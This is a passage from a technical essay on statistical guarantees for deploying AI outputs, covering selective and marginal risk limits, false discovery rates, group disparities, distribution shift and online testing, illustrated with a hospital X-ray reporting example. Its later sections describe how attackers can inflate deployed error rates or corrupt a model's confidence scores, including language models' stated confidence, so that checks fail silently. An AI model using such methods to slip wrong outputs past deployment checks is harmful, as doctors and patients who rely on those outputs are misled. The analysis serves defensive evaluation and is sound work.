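When two safe outputs (those with an expected loss below α) have the same expected loss, the selective formula oddly puts the less valuable one first. For example, if both have an expected loss of 0.02 and their rewards are 0.2 and 1, their scores are −0.15 and −0.03, so the output with reward 0.2 comes first. This is harmless with unlimited data, because the hospital deploys every safe output anyway. With a small calibration set, the rule may stop before it reaches them all. A hospital could instead put the more valuable safe outputs first, which would give the same result with unlimited data.

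### Does the order matter in real data?

In Bai and Jin's simulations, consistent with the theory, scores that took the reward into account earned more total reward, while scores based only on the predicted loss deployed more outputs. The difference was clearest with the sigmoid loss, a smooth version of a right-or-wrong loss, where dividing by the predicted reward changed the ranking most.

The two kinds of score gave similar results in the real applications. For the drug data, one reward was a compound's dissimilarity to a reference set and another was its measured activity. The total reward and the number of compounds selected differed only slightly between the two kinds of score. In the X-ray experiment, a report's reward was four points for each correct label that marked a finding as definitely present or absent, and one point for each other correct label. The reward-based scores gave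 no significant gain there either.

Bai and Jin suggest that dividing by the reward hardly changed the ranking. The definitions would lead one to expect this for the X-ray reports, because a report with many correct labels has both a low loss and a high reward, so ranking by loss already puts the most valuable reports near the top. Dividing by the reward is more likely to matter when valuable outputs are also risky, as with A and B. The hospital then also needs to predict the reward well, since errors in that prediction can undo the benefit of dividing by it, although they can't break the risk guarantee.

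## What do the guarantees say about a single output?

MDR and SDR limits both bound averages, so neither bounds the chance that a particular output is wrong. An individual output can be much riskier than the average. When the hospital decides about one scan at a time, an SDR limit doesn't even bound the error rate among the reports it deploys.

### A batch of one

With a single input, the SDR formula becomes

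SDR = E[ L · ψ / max(1, ψ) ] = E[L · ψ] = MDR

because the denominator is 1 whether the hospital deploys or abstains. The limit therefore covers only the probability that a report is both deployed and wrong. The doctor's risk, the risk given deployment, is larger unless the hospital deploys everything or makes no errors.

The procedures also coincide, because with one p-value the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff of α · k/m is α, which is the marginal rule. With the earlier model, whose error chances range evenly from 0 to 1, a hospital that runs conformal selection at 5% on each scan as it arrives would deploy 31.6% of the reports. It could truthfully claim an SDR of 5%, even though 15.8% of the deployed reports would be wrong.

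The reason is that a batch with no deployments counts as zero. About 68% of the one-scan batches are empty, and their zeros pull the average down from 15.8% to 5%. Larger batches are empty less often, so the effect fades. For the same model, with enough calibration data to ignore sampling error, the figures are:

| Scans per batch | Chance of deploying any report | SDR | Expected share wrong if any are deployed |
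|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 41% | 5% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 68% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Very many | close to 100% | 5% | 5% |

The hospital can bring the two rates together by collecting scans into larger batches, if the patients can wait.

### The positive false discovery rate

The last column is the expected share of discoveries that are false, given that there is at least one discovery. It is the second factor in Benjamini and Hochberg's product for the FDR. Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, named it the *positive false discovery rate*. If a procedure has an FDR of 10% but finds something in only half of its runs, its positive FDR is 20%. Storey points to a 1998 paper that confused the two rates.

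In the table, the positive FDR falls as batches grow because the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff depends on the batch. Storey proved that the positive FDR is the same for every batch size if the threshold is fixed in advance and the cases are independent and come from one population. It then equals the probability that an accepted case is false or, in deployment terms, the risk given deployment.

### Why no rule can promise a low risk given deployment

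Benjamini and Hochberg objected to such a conditional rate because, if every report is wrong, it equals 1 for any rule that ever deploys. Storey replied that 1 is the right answer in that case, since all the deployed reports are false.

Deploying only after seeing plenty of right reports in the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. With a model that is always wrong, such a rule would never deploy a report. But suppose that 1% of the model's reports are right, at random, so that nothing about a scan or its score indicates which ones. Any mixture of right and wrong calibration reports can then occur by chance, including one that satisfies the rule. The new report would still have a 99% chance of being wrong, so the risk given deployment is 99%, however rarely the rule deploys. Only a rule that never deploys for any model avoids this.

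The MDR and SDR can stay low in this example because deployment is so rare. Bai and Jin therefore describe risk given deployment as hard to control with limited data and no assumptions about the model, and they control the SDR instead.

High-probability certificates can bound the risk given deployment because they allow a probability δ of certifying a threshold whose risk exceeds α. At α = 5% and δ = 10%, a threshold fixed in advance passes if all 45 accepted calibration reports are right. If the true error rate among accepted reports is 6%, the threshold still passes with probability 0.94⁴⁵, or 6.2%, which is below δ.

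However, the chance that an issued certificate is false can be higher than δ. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run this test, and the true error rate is 6% in 900 of them and 1% in the other 100. About 56 of the first group and 64 of the second would pass, so nearly half of the certificates would be false. If all 1,000 hospitals had an error rate of 6%, every certificate would be false. Someone who looks only at certified systems therefore faces the same problem as a doctor who looks only at deployed reports.

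Storey instead suggests fixing the threshold first and then estimating the positive FDR, erring on the high side. The estimate can be 60% or 100% if the model is bad, so the method doesn't have to guarantee an error rate that the model can't achieve. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the number of false discoveries in conformal selection at every p-value cutoff. A hospital might learn from such a bound that probably at most three of its 40 deployed reports are wrong, but not which ones.

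### The average and the borderline case

Even if the risk given deployment is exactly 5%, some deployed outputs are much riskier than others. In the model with evenly spread error chances, a 5% SDR limit allows outputs with up to a 10% chance of error, and a 5% MDR limit allows up to 31.6%. The selective rule deploys 100 of every 1,000 outputs. The ten safest of those 100 have an average error chance of 0.5%, and the ten riskiest average 9.5%.

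Statisticians measure this variation with the *local false discovery rate*, which Efron and colleagues introduced in 2001. It is the probability that a finding is false given the exact value of its test statistic. The ordinary false discovery rate is the probability given only that the statistic passed the cutoff, so it is the average of the local rates beyond the cutoff.

*Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007) analyses a comparison of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate tumours and 50 without. In one tail of the results, 25 genes passed a cutoff, and the estimated false discovery rate among them was 10.5%. The local rate was 20% at the cutoff and 1% for much stronger results. A scientist following up a gene near the cutoff therefore faced about twice the average risk, the same ratio as in the evenly spread model.

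The ratio can be much larger. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) repeated the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper. In some settings, the last discovery accepted was false more than 30% of the time, even though the FDR was at most 5%.

This happens because strong discoveries loosen the cutoff for weak ones. Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis (2026) illustrate this with four hypotheses in *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values*. If a researcher tests only these four, the smallest p-value is compared with a first cutoff of α/4. Adding four hypotheses with p-values near zero raises that cutoff to 5α/8. At α = 10%, it rises from 2.5% to 6.25%, although the evidence about the original four hasn't changed. A researcher could exploit this by adding hypotheses that are easy to reject.

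### Limiting the risk of the last discovery

Soloff and colleagues propose a procedure that limits the chance that the last discovery is false. Suppose six of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.03 and 0.055, and the other four give p-values above 0.3. At α = 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts the first six.

If all ten null hypotheses were true, we would expect 10 · 0.055 = 0.55 p-values up to 0.055. There are six, so a rough estimate of the false share is 0.55/6, or 9%. But only two of the six are between 0.003 and 0.055, where we would expect 0.52 by chance, so the estimated false share for those two is 0.52/2, or 26%.

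The *support line procedure* of Soloff and colleagues accepts the k smallest p-values, where k minimises

k-th smallest p-value − ℓ · k/m

and ℓ is the chosen limit. It counts the p-value for k = 0 as zero and takes the largest k if there is a tie. In effect, each extra discovery may raise the p-value cutoff by an average of at most ℓ/m. With ℓ = 10% and ten tests, that is 0.01 per discovery. Going from four discoveries to six would raise the cutoff by 0.052, far more than the 0.02 allowed, so the procedure stops at four.

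Soloff and colleagues proved that the chance that the last discovery is false is then ℓ times the share of true null hypotheses. The proof needs independent p-values that are uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true. Conformal p-values in the same batch share a calibration set, so they are not independent, and a hospital can't rely on the guarantee when it applies the procedure to them. Zhu and colleagues extended the guarantee to some p-values that are valid only on average across the hypotheses, but showed that for others the chance of a false last discovery can be far above its target.

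People should not judge a limit on the last discovery to be stricter than an FDR limit by comparing the two at the same level, because the same person would choose a different level for each. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks a false discovery is four times as bad as a missed one. This person should accept findings with a local rate of up to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A list with an *average* rate of 20% would be worthless to them, because the harm from the false findings would cancel the benefit of the true ones. They would therefore choose a lower FDR target, perhaps 10%.

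Chow's rule also applies to each output separately. An average risk of 5% among the deployed reports doesn't show whether the last one was worth deploying.

### Other information about the case

A local rate is an average over all the cases with the same score. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) shows how much other information about a case can change its rate. For example, a gene's test result might give a local rate of 40% when 90% of all genes are unrelated to the disease. If earlier research had given this gene a 50% chance of being related, the same test result would give a rate of 6.9%.

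Such information can also raise the risk. A doctor may know that a patient has an implant that often causes model errors, even though the scan gets an ordinary score. Xiang and colleagues note that their local rate suits someone who doesn't know or doesn't care which hypothesis produced the result. Someone with relevant knowledge may need to compare the case with a smaller group of similar cases.

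### Groups with higher error rates

An average can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. Suppose a hospital deploys 1,000 reports and 50 are wrong, which meets a 5% limit overall. Of the 900 reports for adults, 27 are wrong, an error rate of 3%. Of the 100 reports for children, 23 are wrong, an error rate of 23%.

The MDR allows even more. If 5% of all patients are children, the hospital could deploy a wrong report for every child and still have an MDR of 5%, as long as it deployed no wrong reports for adults.

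Abstaining can widen these differences. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) examined five data sets of images and text, including chest X-rays. As the models abstained more, average accuracy improved, but the gaps between groups often grew, and accuracy fell in some groups.

This can happen when a model relies on a misleading clue. For example, it may have learned to associate a disease with a medical device that many patients with the disease wear. It will then be confidently wrong about some patients who have the disease but no device. Suppose the model is right for 40 of 100 such patients, and the hospital keeps only the 50 predictions above a confidence threshold. If 35 of those are wrong, accuracy in this group falls from 40% to 30%. In a group where the model is usually right, the same threshold removes mostly errors.

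Jones, Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, stricter thresholds help a group if the model's accuracy on that group without abstention is above 50%, and hurt it if that accuracy is below 50%. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in all groups. A stricter threshold could therefore make the worst group's results worse, so a hospital may need to fix the model itself.

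### Guarantees for each group

The most direct remedy is to calibrate separately for each group. A hospital could calibrate its rule for children using only children's scans, and the guarantee would then hold for children on average.

This raises the minimum number of accepted calibration cases from 45 for one certificate to 900 for 20 groups. On average, up to two of the 20 thresholds could still be unsound, since each has a 10% chance of failure. To be 90% confident in all 20 at once, the hospital could use δ = 0.5% for each, which requires at least 104 accepted cases per group, or 2,080 in total.

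The hospital can also calibrate on patients who share the same true condition, even though it doesn't know a new patient's condition. In the earlier mammogram example, where the program missed two of the five cancers, the hospital could choose the threshold using only calibration cases with cancer. The marginal formula then bounds the share of cancers missed. At a 5% limit, the hospital needs at least 19 cancer cases, and if 0.5% of women have cancer, finding them takes about 3,800 mammograms.

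Smaller groups make the guarantee more relevant to each patient but leave fewer cases for calibration. The smallest possible group is a single exact input, and a guarantee for every such group is impossible without further assumptions, at least for prediction intervals of finite length.

### Selection-conditional coverage

*Selection-conditional coverage* is a guarantee for prediction sets or intervals that applies only to the selected cases:

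P(the interval contains the truth | the case was selected) ≥ 1 − α

Ordinary conformal intervals can miss the truth more often than intended among selected cases. *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simulation where cases arrive one at a time and the target miss rate is 10%. In one run, the ordinary intervals missed in 21% of the selected cases, while the paper's own method missed in 7.6%. An older method that corrects for selection missed in only 1.6%, but its intervals were excessively wide.

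The method of Bao and colleagues calibrates on past cases that would have passed a similar selection. It chooses them so that swapping the new case with one of the past cases would not change the selection, which restores exchangeability. The guarantee then holds for each decision separately and doesn't require a batch.

This is consistent with the proof that no rule can guarantee a low risk given deployment, because an interval can be widened. If the model's predictions are useless, the method can widen the interval until it includes every possible value, and the guarantee holds trivially. A hospital can't do the same with a finished X-ray report, which it can only deploy or withhold.

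Selecting the right past cases is difficult. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, found that an earlier version of Bao and colleagues' method lacked the claimed coverage. That version checked whether the past and new cases would have received the same decision at the time the past case arrived. Sale and Ramdas require the same decisions at every earlier time, which restores the guarantee but leaves fewer calibration cases. In a simulation with 30 cases, about 18% of their intervals were infinitely long.

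The published version of *CAP* uses a revised rule and proves that it works. Bao and colleagues report that this rule always keeps at least as many calibration cases as Sale and Ramdas's rule, but it too sometimes gives infinite intervals.

Selection-conditional coverage still averages over all the selected cases. If 5% of the selected intervals miss the true value, the misses could all come from the same group of patients.

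### Calibrated probabilities

A hospital could instead attach an estimated error probability to each report. The estimates are *calibrated* if, among the reports marked 10%, about 10% are wrong, and likewise for every other value.

Calibrated estimates can still be uninformative. If 5% of deployed reports are wrong, marking every report "5%" is perfectly calibrated. Xiang and colleagues proved that the local false discovery rate is the most detailed calibrated forecast that uses only the test statistic. Any other such forecast averages the local rates over cases to which it assigns the same value.

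The hospital would have to estimate the local rates. This takes a reasonably large number of cases and usually an assumption, such as that the risk changes smoothly with the score. Strong dependence between cases makes the estimates less reliable.

Marking each report with the strictest SDR target at which the hospital would still have deployed it can understate that report's risk. This target is the equivalent of the *q-value* in hypothesis testing, which understates the chance that an individual finding is false. Xiang and colleagues simulated 3,000 tests in which 95% of the null hypotheses were true. About half of the findings with a q-value near 25% were false, compared with about a quarter of those with an estimated local rate near 25%.

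## Do the guarantees hold when inputs change or are attacked?

The MDR and SDR guarantees both assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set, and either can fail if they don't. A hospital can correct for a change in its mix of patients if it knows or can estimate the change, but it can't correct for a kind of input it has never seen. Attackers who control a small share of the inputs can raise the marginal risk by only a limited amount, but they can raise the selective risk much more. For a model that keeps being updated, a different method, with its own assumptions, tests the released outputs one by one.

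### Where the proofs need exchangeability

Both proofs rely on the new case being equally likely to be any of the n + 1 pooled cases, so its expected share of the total deployed loss is 1/(n + 1). If new scans produce low-scoring wrong reports twice as often as the calibration scans did, a rule with a 5% MDR target and a large calibration set would have an MDR of about 10%.

The selective rule has the same weakness, because it estimates the losses of new reports below a threshold from the calibration set. It counts those reports directly, so it does adjust if more or fewer new reports get low scores.

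Inputs can change in two ways. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but each kind stays as risky as before, for example when a hospital starts to receive more children. Alternatively, the same kind of input can become riskier, for example when a new disease looks like a familiar one on an X-ray. Weighting the calibration cases corrects only for a covariate shift.

### Correcting for a new mix of inputs

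Bai and Jin give each input a weight w, which is how common that kind of input is among new cases divided by how common it was when the hospital collected its calibration set. If children go from 10% of patients to 30%, a child's scan gets a weight of 3, and an adult's gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The marginal check becomes

(w of the new case + sum of w · L for calibration cases at scores ≤ the new score) / (w of the new case + sum of all calibration weights) ≤ α

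If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary check.

For example, suppose the calibration set has 180 adults and 20 children, so the weights add up to 140 + 60 = 200. A new report has five wrong calibration reports at or below its score, three for adults and two for children. The ordinary check gives (1 + 5)/201, or 3.0%, so the hospital deploys the report at α = 5%. With weights, the answer depends on the patient:

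- For an adult, the check gives (0.78 + 2.33 + 6)/200.78, or 4.5%, so the hospital deploys the report.
- For a child, it gives (3 + 2.33 + 6)/203, or 5.6%, so the hospital withholds it.

The two reports have the same score, but the new case's unknown loss counts for more if the patient is a child. A larger calibration set shrinks the difference between the two results.

The proof needs one change. Given the n + 1 pooled cases in an unknown order, the chance that case k is the new one is now wₖ/W, where W is the total weight. For a case at or below the threshold, the weighted e-value is W divided by the total weighted loss at or below the threshold. Averaging L · e over the cases that could be the new one gives

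(w₁/W) · L₁ψ₁e + (w₂/W) · L₂ψ₂e + … = (w₁L₁ψ₁ + w₂L₂ψ₂ + …) · e/W = 1

As before, the hospital takes the smallest e-value over all possible losses, which keeps E[L · e] at or below 1 for the new population.

For the selective risk, the hospital weights the calibration losses but not the new reports in the batch, because those already come from the new population. It then applies the e-BH procedure as usual. If the hospital knows the weights exactly, both guarantees hold for any sample size.

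Inputs with large weights need more calibration data. At α = 5%, the hospital can deploy a report only if the calibration weights add up to at least 19 times the weight of the new case. A kind of scan that has become ten times as common therefore needs about 190 calibration cases instead of 19. If a kind of scan could not have appeared in the calibration set, it has no finite weight and the method doesn't apply.

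### What is lost when the weights are estimated

Hospitals rarely know the weights. Bai and Jin estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of being new, the estimated weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This doesn't require knowing which of the new reports are right.

With estimated weights, the guarantees become *asymptotic*. Bai and Jin proved that the MDR and SDR are at most α in the limit of infinite data, if the estimated weights approach the true ones and the risk changes smoothly near the threshold. The theorem doesn't bound how far the risk could exceed α with a finite number of calibration cases, such as 1,000.

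A wrong weight makes the risk estimate wrong. Suppose that at some threshold the hospital deploys a wrong report for 2% of adults and 14% of children. If the estimated weights imply that 25% of patients are children but the true share is 30%, the estimated MDR is 5.0% while the true MDR is 5.6%.

Predicting the loss can provide further protection against errors in the weights. The hospital predicts the loss for each new input and averages the predictions, counting inputs above a cutoff as zero. It then adjusts the calibration weights until the weighted average of the predicted losses in the calibration set matches this average. In the example, if the predictions were right, the average for the new patients would be 5.6%, and adjusting the weights to match it at that threshold would remove the error even if the weights were still wrong in other ways.

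Bai and Jin call the result *double robustness*. When the weights are balanced in this way at a suitable cutoff, the risk is at most α in the limit if either the weights or the loss predictions are right. Weights taken directly from a classifier don't have this property in general. The proof also requires bounded weights and a collection of new inputs, and the bound isn't guaranteed if both models are wrong.

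### Simulations with three shifts

Bai and Jin tested estimated weights on simulated data with 20 input variables and three kinds of shift. A classifier learned the weights from 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs. In the first shift, the chance of keeping an input depended on a weighted sum of five variables. In the second, it depended on products of variables and a sine curve. In the third, inputs near either of two points were more likely to be kept.

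Both risks stayed under control in all three cases. For the selective rule, both forms of randomised boosting allowed many more deployments than the unboosted version.

The shifts were fairly mild, however. Their formulas imply that the most favoured inputs were only about 1.6, 4.7 and 2.4 times as likely to be kept as the least favoured. In the drug experiment, the ratio was below 2. Bai and Jin don't report results for the unweighted rules, so we can't tell how much of the control came from the weights. They also don't describe a balancing step in the experiments, which leaves double robustness untested.

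### New kinds of machine and new image generators

Larger changes can break a certified threshold. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, studied systems that detect faulty machines from sound and systems that detect AI-generated images. An error is a missed fault or a fake image accepted as real, and the detector can abstain. They compared certified thresholds with uncertified ones, which only keep the observed error rate in the calibration set within the limit. The certificates allowed a 10% chance of failure.

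The first experiments used simulated data with no shift and 200 calibration cases. With a 5% limit on the risk given deployment, the uncertified threshold exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The certified thresholds never exceeded their limits in 2,700 simulated runs, but at a 5% limit they deployed almost nothing. At a 10% limit, with errors in 10% of all inputs, the threshold based on an exact binomial bound deployed 55% of inputs, while the one based on Hoeffding's inequality still deployed none.

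Zhou and Wang then simulated six groups of inputs, calibrated on three of them and tested on the other three. The two tighter certified methods exceeded their limits in 9% to 30% of trials. When the researchers mixed all six groups into both the calibration and test sets, the same methods failed in at most 1% of trials. Monitoring the deployment rate would not have revealed the problem. At a 10% limit, the binomial method deployed 64% of inputs in the mixed data and 62% from the new groups, while its failure rate rose from zero to 27%.

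The abstract describes the 9–30% range as the result for unseen machine types or image generators, but it comes from the simulated groups. The results for real data were mixed:

| Test of the binomial bound | Limit on the risk given deployment | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated new groups | 5% | 11% |
| Simulated new groups | 10% | 27% |
| Simulated new groups | 20% | 30% |
| New image generators | 10% | 2% |
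| New image generators | 20% | 6% |
| New machine types, three of four scores | 40% | 18–26% |

The failure rates for new image generators are within the 10% that the certificate allows, but they are averages over random choices of which three of the seven generators to treat as new. At the 20% limit, the threshold never failed if the new generators included at most one of the three hardest to detect. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. Only one of the 35 possible choices includes all three, so the average stayed within 10% even though that choice always failed. For sounds, almost all the failures came from one type of machine, valves.

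A hospital with a new scanner could face the same problem, because the average in a table like this wouldn't show whether its scanner was an easy case or a hard one.

One remedy is to certify a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In the simulated groups, this reduced the binomial method's failure rate to between 0% and 7%, but at a 10% limit the share deployed fell from 62% to 2%. It also doesn't guarantee anything for a new group, which could be harder than any known group.

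### Attackers who supply some of the inputs

An attacker can choose inputs for which the model's output is wrong but still deployed. A hypothetical hospital deploys 10% of its model's outputs, and 5% of those are wrong. Out of 10,000 inputs, it deploys 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, so the marginal deployment risk (MDR) is 0.5%.

Suppose attackers supply 500 of every 10,000 inputs, and the hospital deploys the outputs for all 500, all of which are wrong. It also deploys 950 outputs from the other 9,500 inputs, with 47.5 expected errors. In total, 547.5 of the 1,450 deployed outputs are expected to be wrong. The MDR rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%, and the risk given deployment rises from 5% to about 38%.

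The MDR can't rise by more than the attackers' share of inputs. If that share is a and the deployment rule stays fixed, then

MDR after = (1 − a) · MDR before + a · MDR on the attackers' inputs

The last MDR is at most 1, so the increase is at most a · (1 − MDR before), which is never more than a. The same limit applies without an attacker, so a fault that affects at most 5% of the inputs can add at most 5 percentage points to the MDR.

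The selective risk is less stable because the attackers' outputs make up a larger share of the deployed outputs than of the inputs. Let c be the deployment rate and r the risk given deployment before the attack. In the worst case, where every attack succeeds, the risk given deployment rises by

a · (1 − r) / ((1 − a) · c + a)

When a is much smaller than c and the initial risk is low, this is close to a/c. At a 10% deployment rate, a small attack can therefore raise the risk that doctors face by up to about ten times the attackers' share. The table shows the effect of a 5% attackers' share at different deployment rates, with an initial risk given deployment of 5% in each case.

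| Deployment rate before | MDR before | MDR after | Risk given deployment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 37.8% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 5.0% | 84.8% |

A cautious hospital that deploys few outputs is therefore the most exposed, as far as its doctors are concerned.

The hospital can allow for an attack by setting a stricter MDR limit. To keep the MDR at or below 5% when attackers supply up to 2% of the inputs, it could set α to (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 3.1%. For the risk given deployment, a stricter target may not be enough. Even if all its deployed outputs for ordinary inputs were correct, the hospital would have to deploy outputs for at least 39% of those inputs to keep this risk at or below 5% under the same attack.

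Attack reports with very low p-values would also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for the rest of the batch, as the easily rejected hypotheses did in the earlier example. The hospital might then deploy ordinary reports that it would otherwise have withheld. A threshold fixed in advance doesn't depend on the other reports in the batch.

### Attacks on confidence scores

Attackers can also change a model's confidence score without changing its answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, did this to image classifiers by making very small changes to the images. With full access to an EfficientNet model, they changed its scores so that nearly all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Its accuracy stayed at 77.7%, so someone monitoring only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the attack.

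The attack changed every image, so the limit based on the attackers' share doesn't help here. The predictions didn't change, so the MDR still can't exceed the model's overall error rate of 22.3%, however badly the score ranks them. The risk given deployment isn't capped by that error rate, and it came close to 100%.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, a model that learns when to abstain. In one version, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 8.3%. The model accepted 77.8% of the images, so the MDR after the attack was about 6.5%. Its error rate across all images was also about 6.5%, so it accepted practically all of its errors and abstained almost only on images it had classified correctly.

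Attacks also worked without access to the target model. For one classifier, the average selective risk over all thresholds rose from 7% to 46%, while a random ranking would have given about 24%. Combining several models made the scores more resistant, but standard training against adversarial images gave little protection. Galil and El-Yaniv note that large attacks are harder in practice because the attacker has to know, or guess well, which predictions are right.

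*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks on the confidence that a language model states along with its answer. The attacks, which were meant to preserve the meaning of the questions, reduced average confidence by up to 30%. They often changed the answers too, in the worst case for every question the model had originally got right. Most of the defences tested didn't work or made things worse. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old.

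Lower confidence mainly causes a system to abstain. If an attack made a hospital withhold every report, its MDR and SDR would both fall to zero, but its radiologists would have to read every scan themselves. The attack could therefore look like an improvement unless the hospital also tracked its deployment rate. The changed answers are a more direct threat, because a wrong answer might still have a high enough confidence score to be deployed.

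### Testing a model that keeps changing

Some models change by design, like the hospital chatbot that Khosravi and Huo imagine, which learns from new cases every week. Its past answers therefore aren't exchangeable with its future ones. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, keeps testing a list of score thresholds as answers arrive instead of relying on a fixed calibration set for its guarantee.

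For each threshold and answer, the method records ψ · (L − α), the number used earlier to avoid dividing by the deployment rate. Here it is 1 − α for a released answer that fails the automatic check, −α for a released answer that passes and 0 for a withheld answer. Withheld answers must count as 0 because the method tests the failure rate among released answers only. Suppose a hospital releases 200 of 1,000 answers, and 20 of the released answers and 20 of the withheld ones fail. The failure rate over all answers is 4%, below a 5% limit, but the rate among released answers is 10%.

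The method then treats each threshold as a bet that the threshold is safe. The stake starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 − b · (the number recorded)

where b is the size of the bet, chosen before the answer is checked. The stake grows when a released answer passes, shrinks when one fails and stays the same when the threshold would withhold the answer. If the threshold is unsafe throughout, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A stake that large is therefore good evidence of safety. The method releases answers up to the highest threshold with enough evidence, and until there is one, it releases nothing. The required stake is higher than 1/δ in practice because the method tests 15 thresholds at once.

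### What "valid at every time" means

An ordinary test is valid only at one moment chosen in advance. If a hospital ran a new test every month, each with a 10% chance of error, an unsafe system would have a 72% chance of passing at least once in a year, assuming the tests are independent. With the betting method, δ bounds the chance of error across all moments together, so the hospital can check the results after every answer and stop whenever it likes.

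The bound isn't exactly α, however. Khosravi and Huo proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers is at all times at most α plus an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The main part of the margin is a constant times

√((ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e)) / N)

where N is the number of released answers and e is the base of natural logarithms. With δ = 10%, the square root is about 20 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2 points after 10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a hospital will meet a strict 5% cap from the first day. No method could, because if the first released answer fails, the failure rate is 100%.

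### The assumptions behind it

The model and its score may change between answers, but only on the basis of earlier answers. A looser threshold must release everything that a stricter one does, and must have at least as high a failure rate. The checker must give a definite verdict, and the method also needs verdicts on withheld answers to test looser thresholds. The release decision doesn't use the verdict on the current answer. If the hospital had that verdict before release, it could block every answer that failed.

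The bound also requires the set of safe thresholds to stay fairly stable, because evidence gathered before an attack can't show that a threshold is still safe once the attack begins. With the published formula for the bet, the basic version of the method could go on releasing wrong answers indefinitely. For example, suppose that α = 5% and δ = 10%, and that a threshold has released 10,000 answers without a failure, but every answer from then on fails. The bet shrinks as failures accumulate and reaches zero after about 526 failures, when they make up 5% of the total. The stake then stops falling, but it is still far above the level needed for certification.

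Khosravi and Huo have another version for changing conditions, which divides time into periods and collects evidence from scratch in each one. This discards old certificates, but the hospital has to certify thresholds again each period. At α = 5% and δ = 10%, the published formula requires about 2,000 passing answers in a row to certify a threshold in the first period, even if that threshold would release every answer.

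### Results on benchmark and adversarial streams

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. They used six risk limits from 5% to 30% and ran ten streams for each set and limit, 480 in all. No stream exceeded its limit. At one selected limit for each set, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers, averaging 53%. Five simpler online methods exceeded the same limits in every stream. Conformal risk control stayed within them but released no answers on six of the eight sets.

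The 72% figure comes from 1,055 school mathematics questions at a 5% limit. The published formula couldn't have certified any threshold in one pass through so few questions. Presumably, either the streams repeated the questions or the software used larger bets.

Five further tests, totaling 10,300 rounds, updated the models as they ran. The method stayed within its limits in all 100 replications and released at least half of the answers. However, the replications shuffled answers from a single run of each model. Shuffling mixes early answers with late ones, so it removes much of the drift the method is supposed to handle. The tests also used limits between 15% and 40%, well above the 5% in the hospital's contract.

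For the adversarial tests, the researchers arranged medical and mathematics questions in 16 difficult orders and ran ten streams of each. Again, none of the 160 streams exceeded its limit. But in nine of the 16 arrangements, the method released nothing in any stream, so only the other 70 streams tested the failure rate of released answers. Those nine arrangements also contradict the paper's claim that the method kept deploying in every test. Conformal risk control also released nothing in nine arrangements, and it exceeded its limit in 36 of the 160 streams.

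"Adversarial" here refers to the order of the questions. These streams include no attacks like those in Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments, where attackers changed the inputs to distort the score.
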